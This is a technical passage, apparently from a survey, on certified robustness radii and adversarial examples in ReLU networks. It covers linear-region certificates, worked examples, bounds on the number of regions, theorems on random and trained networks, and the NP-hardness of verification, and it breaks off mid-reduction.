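The output layer has no ReLU, so its V and a are the matrix and offset of the whole network for this pattern. A forward pass is enough to find them, because the neurons that are on at each layer determine D_l and therefore the next V and a. Croce and colleagues describe the extra computation over an ordinary forward pass as small. The same reasoning covers convolutional layers, since they are linear. Croce and Hein note in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (2018) that networks with max pooling are piecewise affine too.

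### Why the region is a convex polytope

A first-layer neuron is on where its sum is positive, which is a half-space, the set of points on one side of a hyperplane. Among inputs with the same first-layer pattern, the second-layer sums are affine functions of x, so each second-layer neuron adds another half-space. Later layers work the same way. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) proves this layer by layer for any depth.

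The inputs that share a complete pattern therefore form the intersection of N half-spaces, where N is the number of hidden neurons. This intersection is a convex polytope, possibly unbounded, with at most N faces.

Many neurons contribute no face to a given linear region. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, work through a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each. The first layer computes h_1 = ReLU(x_1), h_2 = ReLU(x_2) and h_3 = ReLU(−x_2), and the second computes the ReLUs of −h_1 + h_2 − h_3, h_2 and h_3. Suppose the first two neurons in each layer are on and the third is off. The six conditions are x_1 > 0, x_2 > 0, −x_2 ≤ 0, x_2 − x_1 > 0, x_2 > 0 and 0 ≤ 0. They reduce to x_1 > 0 and x_2 > x_1, so the region is a wedge and only two of the six neurons contribute a face.

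In deeper layers, a neuron's switching boundary can bend wherever it meets the boundary of an earlier neuron, and can even break into separate pieces, so it need not be a single hyperplane. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017) show this in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*. In their one-input example, a neuron receives 4 ReLU(t) + 2 ReLU(1 − t) − 3. This sum is zero at t = −0.5 and t = 0.5, so the neuron cuts the line in two places. Within any one region of the earlier layers, it can cut the line at most once.

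### The distance to the region's edge and to the local decision boundary

Let Q be the polytope that contains x, and suppose x is not on its boundary, which is true of almost all inputs. The hyperplane on which a neuron switches is at a distance from x given by the linear formula, the size of the neuron's sum divided by the dual norm of its weights. Croce and colleagues take the smallest of these distances:

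d_B(x) = min over hidden neurons (l, j) of |V_(l,j)·x + a_(l,j)| / ‖V_(l,j)‖_q,

where V_(l,j) is row j of V_l. The ball of radius d_B around x crosses none of the hyperplanes, so it lies inside Q. Neurons that contribute no face do not distort the result. The closest hyperplane touches the ball at a point of Q, so it must carry a real part of the boundary.

The second distance uses the output layer. Let V and a be its matrix and offset, and let c be the predicted class. Then

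d_D(x) = min over rivals s of ((V_c − V_s)·x + a_c − a_s) / ‖V_c − V_s‖_q.

The numerator is the margin over class s, so d_D is the robustness radius x would have if the local affine map applied everywhere.

Croce and colleagues prove that comparing the two distances gives either the exact radius or a lower bound:

- If d_D ≤ d_B, then rho(x) = d_D.
- If d_D > d_B, then rho(x) ≥ d_B.

The proof uses the fact that the network and its local affine map agree on the whole ball of radius d_B. Suppose d_D is smaller than d_B. The affine map has no label change closer than d_D, so the network has none either. At distance d_D the affine map reaches its decision boundary, and a slightly longer step changes its label while staying inside Q, where the network's label changes too. The radius is therefore exactly d_D. If d_D is larger than d_B, the affine map keeps its label on the ball of radius d_B,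 so the network does too, but this does not determine the network's label beyond the ball.

If the two distances are equal, the nearest boundary point is on the edge of Q, and the difference between the two class scores may fall to zero there and then rise again, as |1 − t| = ReLU(1 − t) + ReLU(t − 1) does at t = 1. The first case still holds at equality if a tie between two classes counts as a change of label, as Croce and colleagues assume.

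In both cases the smaller of d_B and d_D is a certified radius. Singla and Feizi derived the same bound and named it the simplex certificate. It has a closed form, and they report that it is an order of magnitude faster to compute than earlier certificates for deep networks.

### A network with two inputs

Consider the network

g(x) = 2 − ReLU(x_1) − 3 ReLU(x_2 − 1),

which assigns class A where g is positive and class B elsewhere. Its two hidden neurons switch at x_1 = 0 and x_2 = 1, which gives four regions.

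| x_1 | x_2 | g on this region |
|---|---|---|
| at most 0 | at most 1 | 2 |
| above 0 | at most 1 | 2 − x_1 |
| at most 0 | above 1 | 5 − 3x_2 |
| above 0 | above 1 | 5 − x_1 − 3x_2 |

The decision boundary follows the vertical line x_1 = 2 up to (2, 1), slants to (0, 5/3), and then continues horizontally to the left.

At (0.5, 0.5), g is 1.5. Both switching lines are 0.5 away, so d_B = 0.5. The local map is 2 − x_1, which reaches zero at x_1 = 2, so d_D = 1.5. This is the second case, and the theorem guarantees only that the radius is at least 0.5.

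The nearest point of class B is across the line x_2 = 1, where the map is 5 − x_1 − 3x_2. This formula would equal 3 at (0.5, 0.5), so its zero line is 3/√10 ≈ 0.949 away in l_2. The closest point on that line, (0.8, 1.4), lies in the region where the formula applies. The horizontal part of the boundary is farther away, at about 1.27. The same calculation works in the other norms.

| Norm | d_B | d_D | True radius | Nearest boundary point |
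|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.949 | (0.8, 1.4) |
| l_infinity | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | (1.25, 1.25) |
| l_1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | (0.5, 1.5) |

At (1.7, 0.2) the order is reversed, and d_D is smaller than d_B. The local map is again 2 − x_1, so d_D = 0.3, while the closest switching line is x_2 = 1, so d_B = 0.8. The radius is therefore exactly 0.3, and the nearest point on the decision boundary is (2, 0.2).

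Using d_D alone as a certificate would overstate the l_2 radius at (0.5, 0.5) by 58%. If we replace the weight 3 by 100, d_B and d_D stay the same at this point, but the true radius falls to 0.515, and it approaches 0.5 as the weight grows further. A certificate based only on the region and its affine map therefore cannot safely exceed d_B in this situation.

The distance d_D can also be smaller than the radius. The one-input network 1 − ReLU(t) + ReLU(t − 0.5) has d_D = 0.75 at t = 0.25, but its output never falls below 0.5, so no adversarial example exists at any distance. When d_D is larger than d_B, d_D is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the radius.

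### Why single-region certificates are tiny in ordinary networks

In ordinary networks, d_B is nearly always smaller than d_D. Croce and colleagues trained networks in the usual way on three image datasets and counted the test images with d_D ≤ d_B in l_2, for which the theorem gives the exact radius.

| Dataset | One hidden layer | Ten hidden layers | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
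| German traffic signs | 1.12% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.37% | 0.04% | 0.00% |

The first two architectures both have 1,024 hidden neurons. On MNIST, 0.02% is two images out of 10,000.

The distance d_B is small mainly because the network has many neurons. Each neuron puts a hyperplane near the input, and d_B is the distance to the closest one. If N distances were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the smallest would be 1/(N + 1) on average. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that for randomly initialized networks the average distance to the nearest region boundary is at least a constant divided by N. They then trained fully connected networks on MNIST to between 95% and 98% accuracy and measured the distance at 10,000 points. The average stayed roughly between 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, and was similar for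 random points, training images and test images.

If that rule also holds for the one-layer MNIST network of Croce and colleagues, d_B is between about 0.0004 and 0.0015. The network's average robustness radius is at least 200 times as large, between 0.34 (from a different certificate) and 0.98 (from an attack).

The same holds for a much larger network, ResNet-50, which is convolutional and uses ReLUs. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) measured how far an image can move before the linear prediction made at the original image is off by more than 10%. For ResNet-50, in the direction of greatest predicted sensitivity, the median distance was at most 0.01 in l_2, the smallest distance tested, for images with 150,528 pixel values. The prediction is exact inside a linear region, so the edge of the region must be at least as close as the point where the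 prediction fails, and d_B is therefore at most 0.01 for at least half of the images.

Along random directions, the linear prediction held further for the supervised networks in the study, including ResNet-50, to a median l_2 distance of about 0.2. The regions themselves may be smaller, because a linear prediction can stay accurate across many regions if the gradient changes little between neighbours, as it did in earlier work cited by Szymkowiak and colleagues. This doesn't strengthen the theorem's result, because d_B ends at the first neuron that switches, however small its effect.

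The value of d_B depends on how the network is built, not only on the function it computes. If we add the term 0 × ReLU(x_1 − 0.51) to the two-input example, the output is unchanged everywhere, but d_B at (0.5, 0.5) falls from 0.5 to 0.01.

When Croce and colleagues used d_B and d_D as a training penalty, the theorem gave the exact radius on 99.97% of test images for their one-layer traffic-sign network. *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization* (Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk, 2019) calls the single-region bounds trivial in practice, even for robust models, which is too strong for some networks, including this one. The criticism holds up better on MNIST, where the single-region bound for the penalised one-layer network averaged 0.22, while another certificate proved 0.69 for the same network.

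### Two extensions of the idea

For networks with one hidden layer, Singla and Feizi also propose a certificate that can extend beyond the region containing x. Each activation pattern, including those that no input produces, gives an affine map with its own decision hyperplane, and they bound the distance from x to the closest of these hyperplanes. Checking all 2^N patterns is infeasible for large N, so they let each on/off value range continuously from 0 to 1 and replace the denominator of the distance formula with an upper bound, the product of the layers' norms.

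This makes the calculation easy but the certificate much less precise. In the two-input example at (0.5, 0.5), the smallest numerator is 1.5 and the denominator is √10, so the certificate is 0.474, slightly below d_B. At (1.7, 0.2) it is 0.095, although the theorem gives the exact value of 0.3. The certificate is loose in general because it can never exceed the simple Lipschitz bound, which is the margin divided by the product of the norms. The input's actual pattern is among those considered, so the numerator is at most the margin.

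In *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, Croce and Hein (2019) stay inside one region but cover every l_p norm at once. Let ρ_1 be the smaller of d_B and d_D in l_1, and ρ_∞ the smaller in l_∞. The l_1 ball of radius ρ_1 and the l_∞ ball of radius ρ_∞ both lie in the part of Q where the predicted class wins. That part is a convex polytope, so it also contains every line segment from a point in one ball to a point in the other. These segments fill the convex hull of the two balls, which can be much larger than their union.

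Croce and Hein calculate the largest l_p ball that fits into the hull. Its radius is

ρ_1 / (ρ_1/ρ_∞ − α + α^q)^(1/q),

where α is the fractional part of ρ_1/ρ_∞ and 1/p + 1/q = 1. The formula applies if ρ_1 lies between ρ_∞ and n ρ_∞, with n the number of inputs. When the ratio is a whole number, the l_2 radius is simply the geometric mean √(ρ_1 ρ_∞).

For example, if ρ_1 = 1 and ρ_∞ = 0.1, the convex hull of the l_1 and l_∞ balls guarantees an l_2 radius of 0.316. With 784 inputs, the union of the two balls guarantees a radius of only 0.105. Using the hull can increase the guaranteed radius by a factor of up to about 3.8 for MNIST and 5.3 for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 inputs.

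The convex hull argument works only if both guarantees hold in the same linear region. If they came from a method that covers many regions, the set of inputs with the predicted label might not be convex, and a class boundary could cross the hull without touching either ball. For a single input and a single norm, the theorem does not improve the radius, because computing d_B and d_D directly in l_2, for example, always gives a radius at least as large. The theorem is useful for training because enlarging the region in just two norms gives a guarantee in every l_p norm.

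### How many regions there are

Any certificate much larger than d_B has to account for more than one region, so the number of regions matters. That number depends on how a region is defined, and Stargalla and colleagues identified six non-equivalent definitions in the literature. Some are based on activation patterns. Others are based on pieces of the function, so neighbouring regions with the same affine map can merge. For their six-neuron example, the count ranges from 3 to 7. Unlike the radius, which depends only on the function, d_B depends on the activation patterns.

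With N hidden neurons there are at most 2^N patterns. A single layer of N neurons with n inputs cuts the space with N hyperplanes, and by a formula that Zaslavsky published in 1975 the number of regions is at most

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + ... + C(N, n),

where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s of the N neurons. Ten neurons and two inputs give at most 56 regions, far fewer than the 1,024 possible patterns. If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, however, the sum equals 2^N. A layer of 100 neurons on MNIST images could therefore have about 10^30 regions.

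For deeper networks, Serra and colleagues proved a tighter upper bound on the number of regions by accounting for inactive neurons, which output zero and so leave later layers fewer independent directions to cut. One of their example networks, with two inputs and three layers of two neurons, has 64 possible activation patterns. Their bound is 30 regions, and the network has 20. They also found that depth does not always increase the maximum number of regions. When there are at least as many inputs as total neurons, a single wide layer can have more regions than a deep network of the same size.

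In some deep networks, the number of linear regions comes close to growing exponentially with the number of neurons. Hanin and Rolnick describe a construction by Telgarsky that produces a sawtooth with 2^n teeth from 3n + 4 neurons. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the network's weights and biases, most of the teeth disappeared.

Typical networks have far fewer regions along a line. Hanin and Rolnick drew lines through the origin and a random MNIST training image and counted the regions exactly. There were about as many regions as neurons at initialization, and the number was still within a small factor of that after 20 epochs of training. Hanin and Rolnick also proved, in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), that the average number of patterns in the whole input space at initialization is at most N^n, whatever the depth. In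 experiments the bound was tight during training too, even on tasks that required memorization.

How much this bound helps depends on the number of inputs. ACAS Xu, the aircraft-collision network, has 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs, so N^n is about 2.4 × 10^12, compared with 2^300 ≈ 10^90 conceivable patterns. For a network with 1,000 neurons and 784 pixels, N^n is 10^2352, which is much larger than the 2^1000 ≈ 10^301 conceivable patterns, so the bound rules out none of them.

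Counting the regions exactly is difficult. Serra and colleagues did it for MNIST networks with 22 hidden neurons by encoding the patterns as an optimization problem with yes-or-no variables. Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. With two or more hidden layers, just deciding whether a network has more than one region is NP-hard. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can even approximate the number to within an exponential factor.

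A robustness query involves only the regions that intersect one ball. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) bounds their number by 2^C, where C is the number of neurons that could switch on or off inside the ball. If C = 0, the whole ball lies in one region and the linear formula is enough to answer the query. In the two-input example, the l_2 ball of radius 0.949 around (0.5, 0.5) has C = 2 and intersects all four regions, the maximum the bound allows.

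### Simple pieces that join in complicated ways

In *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026) compare ReLU networks with networks whose units compute powers such as t^3. They measure how hard it is to find the nearest boundary point by the Euclidean distance degree, which is the number of points on the boundary, including complex ones, where the distance from a typical input is stationary. The nearest boundary point is one of these. The degree is 2 for a circle and 4 for an ellipse. For a network with three inputs, one hidden layer of three cubic units and two classes, it is typically 21.

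A hyperplane has degree 1 because the only candidate for the nearest point is the foot of the perpendicular. On each region of a ReLU network, the boundary between two classes is part of a hyperplane, so the local problem is trivial in this sense. Alexandr and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes entirely from the number of relevant regions and how their boundary pieces fit together.

The foot of the perpendicular may fall outside the region, in which case the nearest boundary point within the region is somewhere on the region's edge. Croce and Hein (2018) show that finding this point takes a quadratic program in l_2 and a linear program in l_1 or l_infinity, both of which standard software solves efficiently. But they also found that the solution typically lies where several faces meet. Many regions touch at such a point, and their number grows roughly exponentially with the number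 of faces involved, so the solution does not indicate a single region to examine next. This makes a search across regions slow, which fits with exact verification being NP-complete.

In the two-input example, suppose the input moves right from (0.5, 0.5) along the line x_2 = 0.5. At first the slanted piece of the boundary is closest, at an l_2 distance of (3.5 − x_1)/√10. The distance to the vertical piece, 2 − x_1, shrinks faster, and at x_1 ≈ 1.31 the vertical piece becomes the closest. From there on, d_D = 2 − x_1 is the true radius. The theorem guarantees this only from x_1 = 1.5, where d_D has fallen to d_B = 0.5. Between 1.31 and 1.5 the local map already gives the true radius, but proving it requires checking the region above.

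## Theorems on how small the radius is and how hard it is to compute

In ordinary networks the decision boundary almost never lies inside the input's own linear region, so the linear formula rarely gives the exact radius. Some theorems estimate the radius for random networks, trained networks and whole classes of data. Others show how much computation it can take to find the radius exactly.

### The linear explanation

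Changing every coordinate of x by ε can change a linear score w·x by as much as ε‖w‖_1. Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples by arguing that this amount grows with n, the number of inputs. The growth matters only if the score itself grows more slowly with n.

For random weights, ‖w‖_1 grows faster with n than the typical score does. Suppose the weights are independent normal draws with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Positive and negative products mostly cancel in the score, so its typical size is s‖x‖_2, or about s√n if the coordinates of x have size about 1. An attacker chooses the sign of each coordinate's change so that nothing cancels, and the score then changes by ‖w‖_1, about 0.8sn, per unit of change in each coordinate.

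With n = 784, the median score is about 19s and ‖w‖_1 is about 626s, so the median l_infinity radius is 0.03. The weights have l_2 length 28s, so the median l_2 radius is 0.67, compared with an input length of 28. In general, the l_2 radius of a random linear function is about ‖x‖_2/√n. Random ReLU networks have radii of the same order.

### Random ReLU networks

The theorems concern a network f with one output, whose sign is the predicted label. The network has no biases, and its weights are independent normal draws, scaled so that signals keep roughly the same size from layer to layer. This describes a network before training. The input x is fixed before the weights are drawn.

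*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves that if each layer of a random ReLU network is much narrower than the one before, a change of length ‖x‖_2/√n, up to logarithmic factors, flips the sign of the output with high probability. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves the same for networks with one hidden layer, without requiring the layers to shrink. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the result to any fixed depth, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removes the upper limit on width.

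| Theorem | Hidden layers | Condition on the widths | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | any fixed number | each layer much narrower than the last | many small gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues (ReLU case) | one | above about n(log n)², below exp(n^0.24) | one gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | any fixed number | smallest width, including n, above a power of the logarithm of the largest | one gradient step |
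| Montanari and Wu | one or more | widths grow without limit | one gradient step |

The proof of Bubeck and colleagues rests on three facts about an input of length √n:

- The output f(x) is at most a constant.
- The gradient of f at x has at least constant length.
- The gradient hardly changes within a ball around x whose radius is much larger than a constant.

If the gradient were constant in the ball, f would be linear there. A step of length |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖_2 along the gradient would then bring the output to zero, and a slightly longer step would flip its sign. The actual output differs from this linear prediction by at most the step length times the largest change in the gradient in the ball. This error is small by the third fact, so a step of constant length, which is ‖x‖_2/√n up to a factor, is enough to flip the sign.

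The third fact holds even though a ReLU network's gradient jumps at every region boundary. A step of length 1 crosses many boundaries, but each crossing switches only one neuron among many. For n = 784 and a fixed step of length 1 perpendicular to x, each neuron in the first layer switches with probability arctan(1/28)/π, or about 1.1%. If that layer has 1,000 neurons, about 11 switch, and the rest contribute the same terms to the gradient as before. The affine map at x therefore approximates the output well far outside its own region.

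The gradient direction depends on the weights, so a bound for one fixed direction is not enough. Bubeck and colleagues prove the bound at every point of a fine grid of directions and changes, then extend it to the points in between. Bartlett and colleagues split the change in the gradient into one term per layer and build their grids at the narrowest layers, where the image of the ball has the fewest dimensions. Montanari and Wu need f to be nearly linear only along the gradient. Daniely and Schacham rely on a weaker property. They show that the gradient keeps a minimum length throughout the ball, so following it lowers the output at a steady rate.

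Some limit on depth is necessary. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that when there are at least n³ layers of suitable width, the output is almost the same for all inputs of length 1, with probability at least 0.9. All inputs then get the same label, so no adversarial examples exist. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) covers random convolutional networks of moderate depth.

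### A matching lower bound

The theorems so far bound the radius from above. A bound from below follows from Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*. For a wide random network with H hidden layers and no biases, they proved that the l_2 Lipschitz constant is, up to a constant factor,

√(n(1 + ln H)).

With their scaling of the weights, the typical output has size ‖x‖_2. Dividing this by the Lipschitz constant gives a certified radius of about ‖x‖_2/√(n(1 + ln H)). The upper and lower bounds on the radius of a random network are therefore both of order ‖x‖_2/√n. Depth weakens the lower bound only slightly, since the factor √(1 + ln H) is 1.8 for 10 layers and 2.4 for 100. An earlier upper bound on the Lipschitz constant grew exponentially with depth.

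The theorem requires layers of width at least of order nH⁶(1 + ln H). For 784 inputs and 10 layers, that is about 2.6 billion neurons per layer, before multiplying by the unknown constant. If the biases are drawn from a distribution such as a fixed normal, the proven upper bound on the Lipschitz constant has the larger factor √H + √(ln N) in place of √(1 + ln H), where N here is the width of a layer.

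For l_infinity changes the Lipschitz constant is about n√(1 + ln H), which agrees with the linear explanation. For l_1 changes, a linear function with standard normal weights has a Lipschitz constant of about √(2 ln n), or 3.7 for n = 784. Dirksen and colleagues found that the l_1 constant of a random ReLU network is larger, of order √n, where √n is 28 for the same n. It is larger because the Lipschitz constant is a maximum over all inputs, and at some input the gradient has one very large coordinate. A certificate based on this constant can therefore be far too pessimistic at a typical input.

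### What gradient training selects

Networks have random weights only at the start of training. Daniely and Schacham also tested trained networks, with two to eight layers, which labelled MNIST digits as odd or even. With images rescaled to length 28, gradient descent changed the label of most of 1,000 sampled images by moving them a few units. This agrees with the theory for random networks but does not explain why the radius is still so small after training.

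In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) showed that a robust network fits the data in a setting where they could also determine what training finds, so the lack of such a network can't be the explanation there. They studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and a training set of T inputs of length √n that are nearly at right angles to each other. The robust network has one neuron per training example, which is on for that example and off for all the others. Flipping this network's label on any training example takes a change to the input of order √n, which is the best possible order because the examples are only about that far apart.

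For training, Vardi and colleagues used a theorem by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky. It concerns gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the logistic or exponential loss. Once every training example has the correct label and the loss is small enough, the direction of the weight vector θ converges to a point that satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions of the problem

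minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example,

where y_i is +1 or −1. Vardi and colleagues proved that every such network is fragile. If a constant share of the examples has each label, one vector of length of order √(n/T), added or subtracted according to the label, flips all the training examples. The vector is a multiple of the sum of y_i x_i, so it depends only on the data, and it works for a network of any width and any starting weights.

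The proof limits T to about n divided by the largest inner product between two examples, so the theorem does not cover large training sets. In experiments with many more examples than dimensions, the same vector still flipped the network's classification of almost all the examples.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single examples with k clusters, each with a centre of length √n and normally distributed noise around it. The training set can contain many more than n examples, and the theorem covers new examples from the same distribution. The trained network classifies nearly all new examples correctly, but a change of order √(n/k) is enough to flip its classification of nearly all of them. Some network with k neurons keeps the same classification under every change up to √n/8 on nearly all new examples.

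For example, take n = 10,000 and k = 100 clusters, half with each label, whose centres μ_j are at right angles to each other and have length 100. A linear classifier with weights equal to the sum of y_j μ_j/n has score +1 or −1 at each centre. Its weight vector has length √(k/n) = 0.1, so the radius at a centre is 10. The robust network gives each cluster its own neuron, ReLU(4μ_j·x/n − 2), and adds up the neurons' outputs, each multiplied by y_j. At a centre, only that cluster's neuron is on. Its value is 2 and its weight vector has length 0.04, so no change shorter than 50 can bring the network's output to zero or turn on another neuron. Near a centre, the linear classifier's output depends on all 100 cluster directions, while the robust network's output depends on only one. Frei and colleagues proved that trained ReLU networks, although nonlinear, are sensitive to all the directions, as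 the linear classifier is.

The training objective helps to explain this. Two neurons, one for all the positive clusters and one for all the negative, can produce scores of +1 and −1 at the centres with ½‖θ‖² of about 0.14. The robust network has a value of about 100 when rescaled to the same scores, mostly because each of its neurons has a large bias. Training maximises the margin relative to the size of the weights, which does not maximise the distance in the input space.

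In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) analysed ordinary gradient descent step by step in a similar setting, with small starting weights. They proved that each neuron's weights approach a weighted average of cluster centres, as Min and Vidal had conjectured, and that the resulting network is not robust at distances of order √(n/k). When the training labels identified the cluster instead of only the class, the network learned the centres separately. The two-class classifier built from it was robust at distances of order √n, the best possible, so the architecture was not what prevented robustness.

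A different mechanism operates when the data lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Every gradient update to a first-layer neuron is a combination of training inputs, so it never changes the part of the neuron's random initial weights that is orthogonal to the subspace. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, 2023) shows that this leaves the network with large gradients in directions orthogonal to the subspace. Smaller initial weights or a penalty on large weights can reduce these gradients.

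Even when training does head for the most robust solution, it may take too long to arrive. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analysed a network with one input, two ReLUs and two training examples, at −1 and 1. The best decision boundary is at 0, which gives both examples a radius of 1. Gradient descent converges to it, but for almost all starting weights the remaining distance shrinks only like 1/ln t after t steps. The boundary lies at

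(b_2 − b_1)/(w_1 − w_2),

where the numerator approaches a constant set by the starting weights and the denominator grows like ln t. Halving the error means squaring the number of steps. If the boundary is at 0.1 after a thousand steps, it reaches 0.05 after about a million and 0.025 after about a trillion.

These theorems show that ordinary training can miss a robust network that exists, but not that this is the main cause of fragility in image classifiers. The networks have one hidden layer, and the clusters are nearly at right angles, which makes the data almost linearly separable. The outcome also depends on the type of unit. Smorodinsky and colleagues cite a theorem by Min and Vidal showing that gradient flow finds robust solutions on clustered data when polynomial units replace ordinary ReLUs.

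### Smooth interpolation takes many parameters

A network may also be too small to be robust. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Bubeck and Sellke linked the number of parameters, P, to the smallest Lipschitz constant L with which a model can fit T training examples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the law is

L ≥ √(Tn/P).

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) lists the conditions. The labels must contain some noise, the model must depend smoothly on P parameters of bounded size, and the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, or be a mixture of distributions that do. Isoperimetry means that for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

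Pr(|f(x) − E f(x)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−nt²/(2cL²)),

where E f(x) is the average of f and c is a constant. Points drawn evenly from a sphere of radius 1 satisfy it. The law then applies to models that fit the training labels more closely than the noise level, which means that they memorise part of the noise.

The argument is simplest when the labels are coin flips, 0 or 1. If a function f is fixed before the data are drawn, its average cannot be close to both 0 and 1, so by isoperimetry f takes one of these values with probability at most about exp(−n/L²). About half the labels equal that rare value, so f fits all the labels with probability at most about exp(−Tn/L²), up to a constant in the exponent. A family with P parameters behaves like about exp(P) separate functions, so P must be at least about Tn/L² for one of them to have a real chance of fitting the data. Rearranging this bound gives the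 law.

About T parameters are enough to memorise T labels, but by the law the Lipschitz constant L is then at least about √n. Keeping L of order 1 requires about Tn parameters. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, Tn is about 47 million, and a model with a million parameters would have L of at least about 7. These figures assume that the images satisfy isoperimetry in all 784 pixel dimensions. Real digits vary in far fewer directions, which weakens the bound.

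*The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains why the proof needs the isoperimetry assumption. For a general distribution, only Hoeffding's inequality is available, and it gives the same bound however smooth f is. Isoperimetry gives a faster decay when L is below √(n/c), and the smoothness of f makes fitting harder only in that case. Among papers on other settings, *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) treats networks with weights of any size, and *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) treats inputs whose density has a concave logarithm.

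As Dirksen and colleagues point out, a large Lipschitz constant does not imply a small radius, and the law is limited to the l_2 norm. Training may also converge to a fragile solution even when the network is large enough for a robust one, because the results of Frei and colleagues hold at every width.

### Are small radii unavoidable?

A more pessimistic argument applies to every classifier, whatever its architecture or training. It uses concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional distributions nearly all the probability lies close to any set whose probability is not very small. Gilmer and colleagues' *Adversarial Spheres*, Shafahi and colleagues' *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* and Fawzi and colleagues' *Adversarial Vulnerability for Any Classifier*, all from 2018, develop versions of the argument for spheres, cubes and the output of smooth generative models.

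The calculation is simplest when the n coordinates of the input are independent standard normal variables. Let Φ(a) be the probability that one such variable is below a. If a set of inputs has probability Φ(a), then the inputs within l_2 distance r of the set have probability at least Φ(a + r).

Suppose a classifier gives each of two labels to half of the inputs. Then a = 0 for either label, so with r = 2 at least Φ(2) = 97.7% of inputs have that label or lie within 2 of an input that has it. The remaining inputs, at most 2.3% of the total, have the other label and a radius above 2. Counting both labels, at least 95.4% of inputs have a radius of at most 2. This bound holds for every n, while the typical length of an input is √n, or 28 for 784 coordinates.

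The argument also applies to the set of misclassified inputs. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, then a = −2.33, and 99% of inputs lie within 4.65 of a misclassified one. Only a much lower error rate could increase this distance substantially.

Montanari and Wu note that concentration explains why adversarial examples are so common but not why a single gradient step finds them. Daniely and Schacham object that people recognise images without suffering from adversarial examples, so the interesting cases are those where a robust classifier exists. If they are right, natural images cannot be distributed like the normal vectors in the calculation.

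Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested the pessimistic view on image data in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They measured the l_infinity distance between the closest images with different labels and compared it with the radii researchers usually use in attacks.

| Dataset | Usual radius | Closest training pair | Closest test and training pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
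| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance is more than twice the usual radius, so the balls around training images of different classes do not overlap. A classifier that gives each input the label of its nearest training image is therefore correct and robust at these radii on the whole training set. For CIFAR-10, it would stay correct and robust up to a radius of about 0.106.

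These distances don't fully answer the concentration argument, because they come from a finite sample. In the normal example, suppose the label is the sign of the first coordinate. Among 60,000 random inputs with 784 coordinates, even the closest pair is almost certainly more than 30 apart in l_2, yet 95% of the inputs lie within 2 of the decision boundary. So samples can be widely spaced even when any accurate classifier must have small radii. The measurements by Yang and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists for the labelled images, but not that such a classifier would also label new images correctly. Human vision is better evidence that one could, though not a proof.

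### Why an exact answer can be hard to compute

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. They encoded 3-SAT as a verification problem. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "x_1 or x_2 or not x_3". A solution is easy to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that solves every such problem in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in both halves of the proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer.

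A version of the reduction for local robustness needs only one hidden layer. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The ball is the l_infinity ball of radius 1/2 around (1/2, ..., 1/2), which contains exactly the inputs whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1.

Each clause gets one neuron. For "x_1 or x_2 or not x_3" it is

ReLU(1 − x_1 − x_2 − (1 − x_3)) = ReLU(x_3 − x_1 − x_2).

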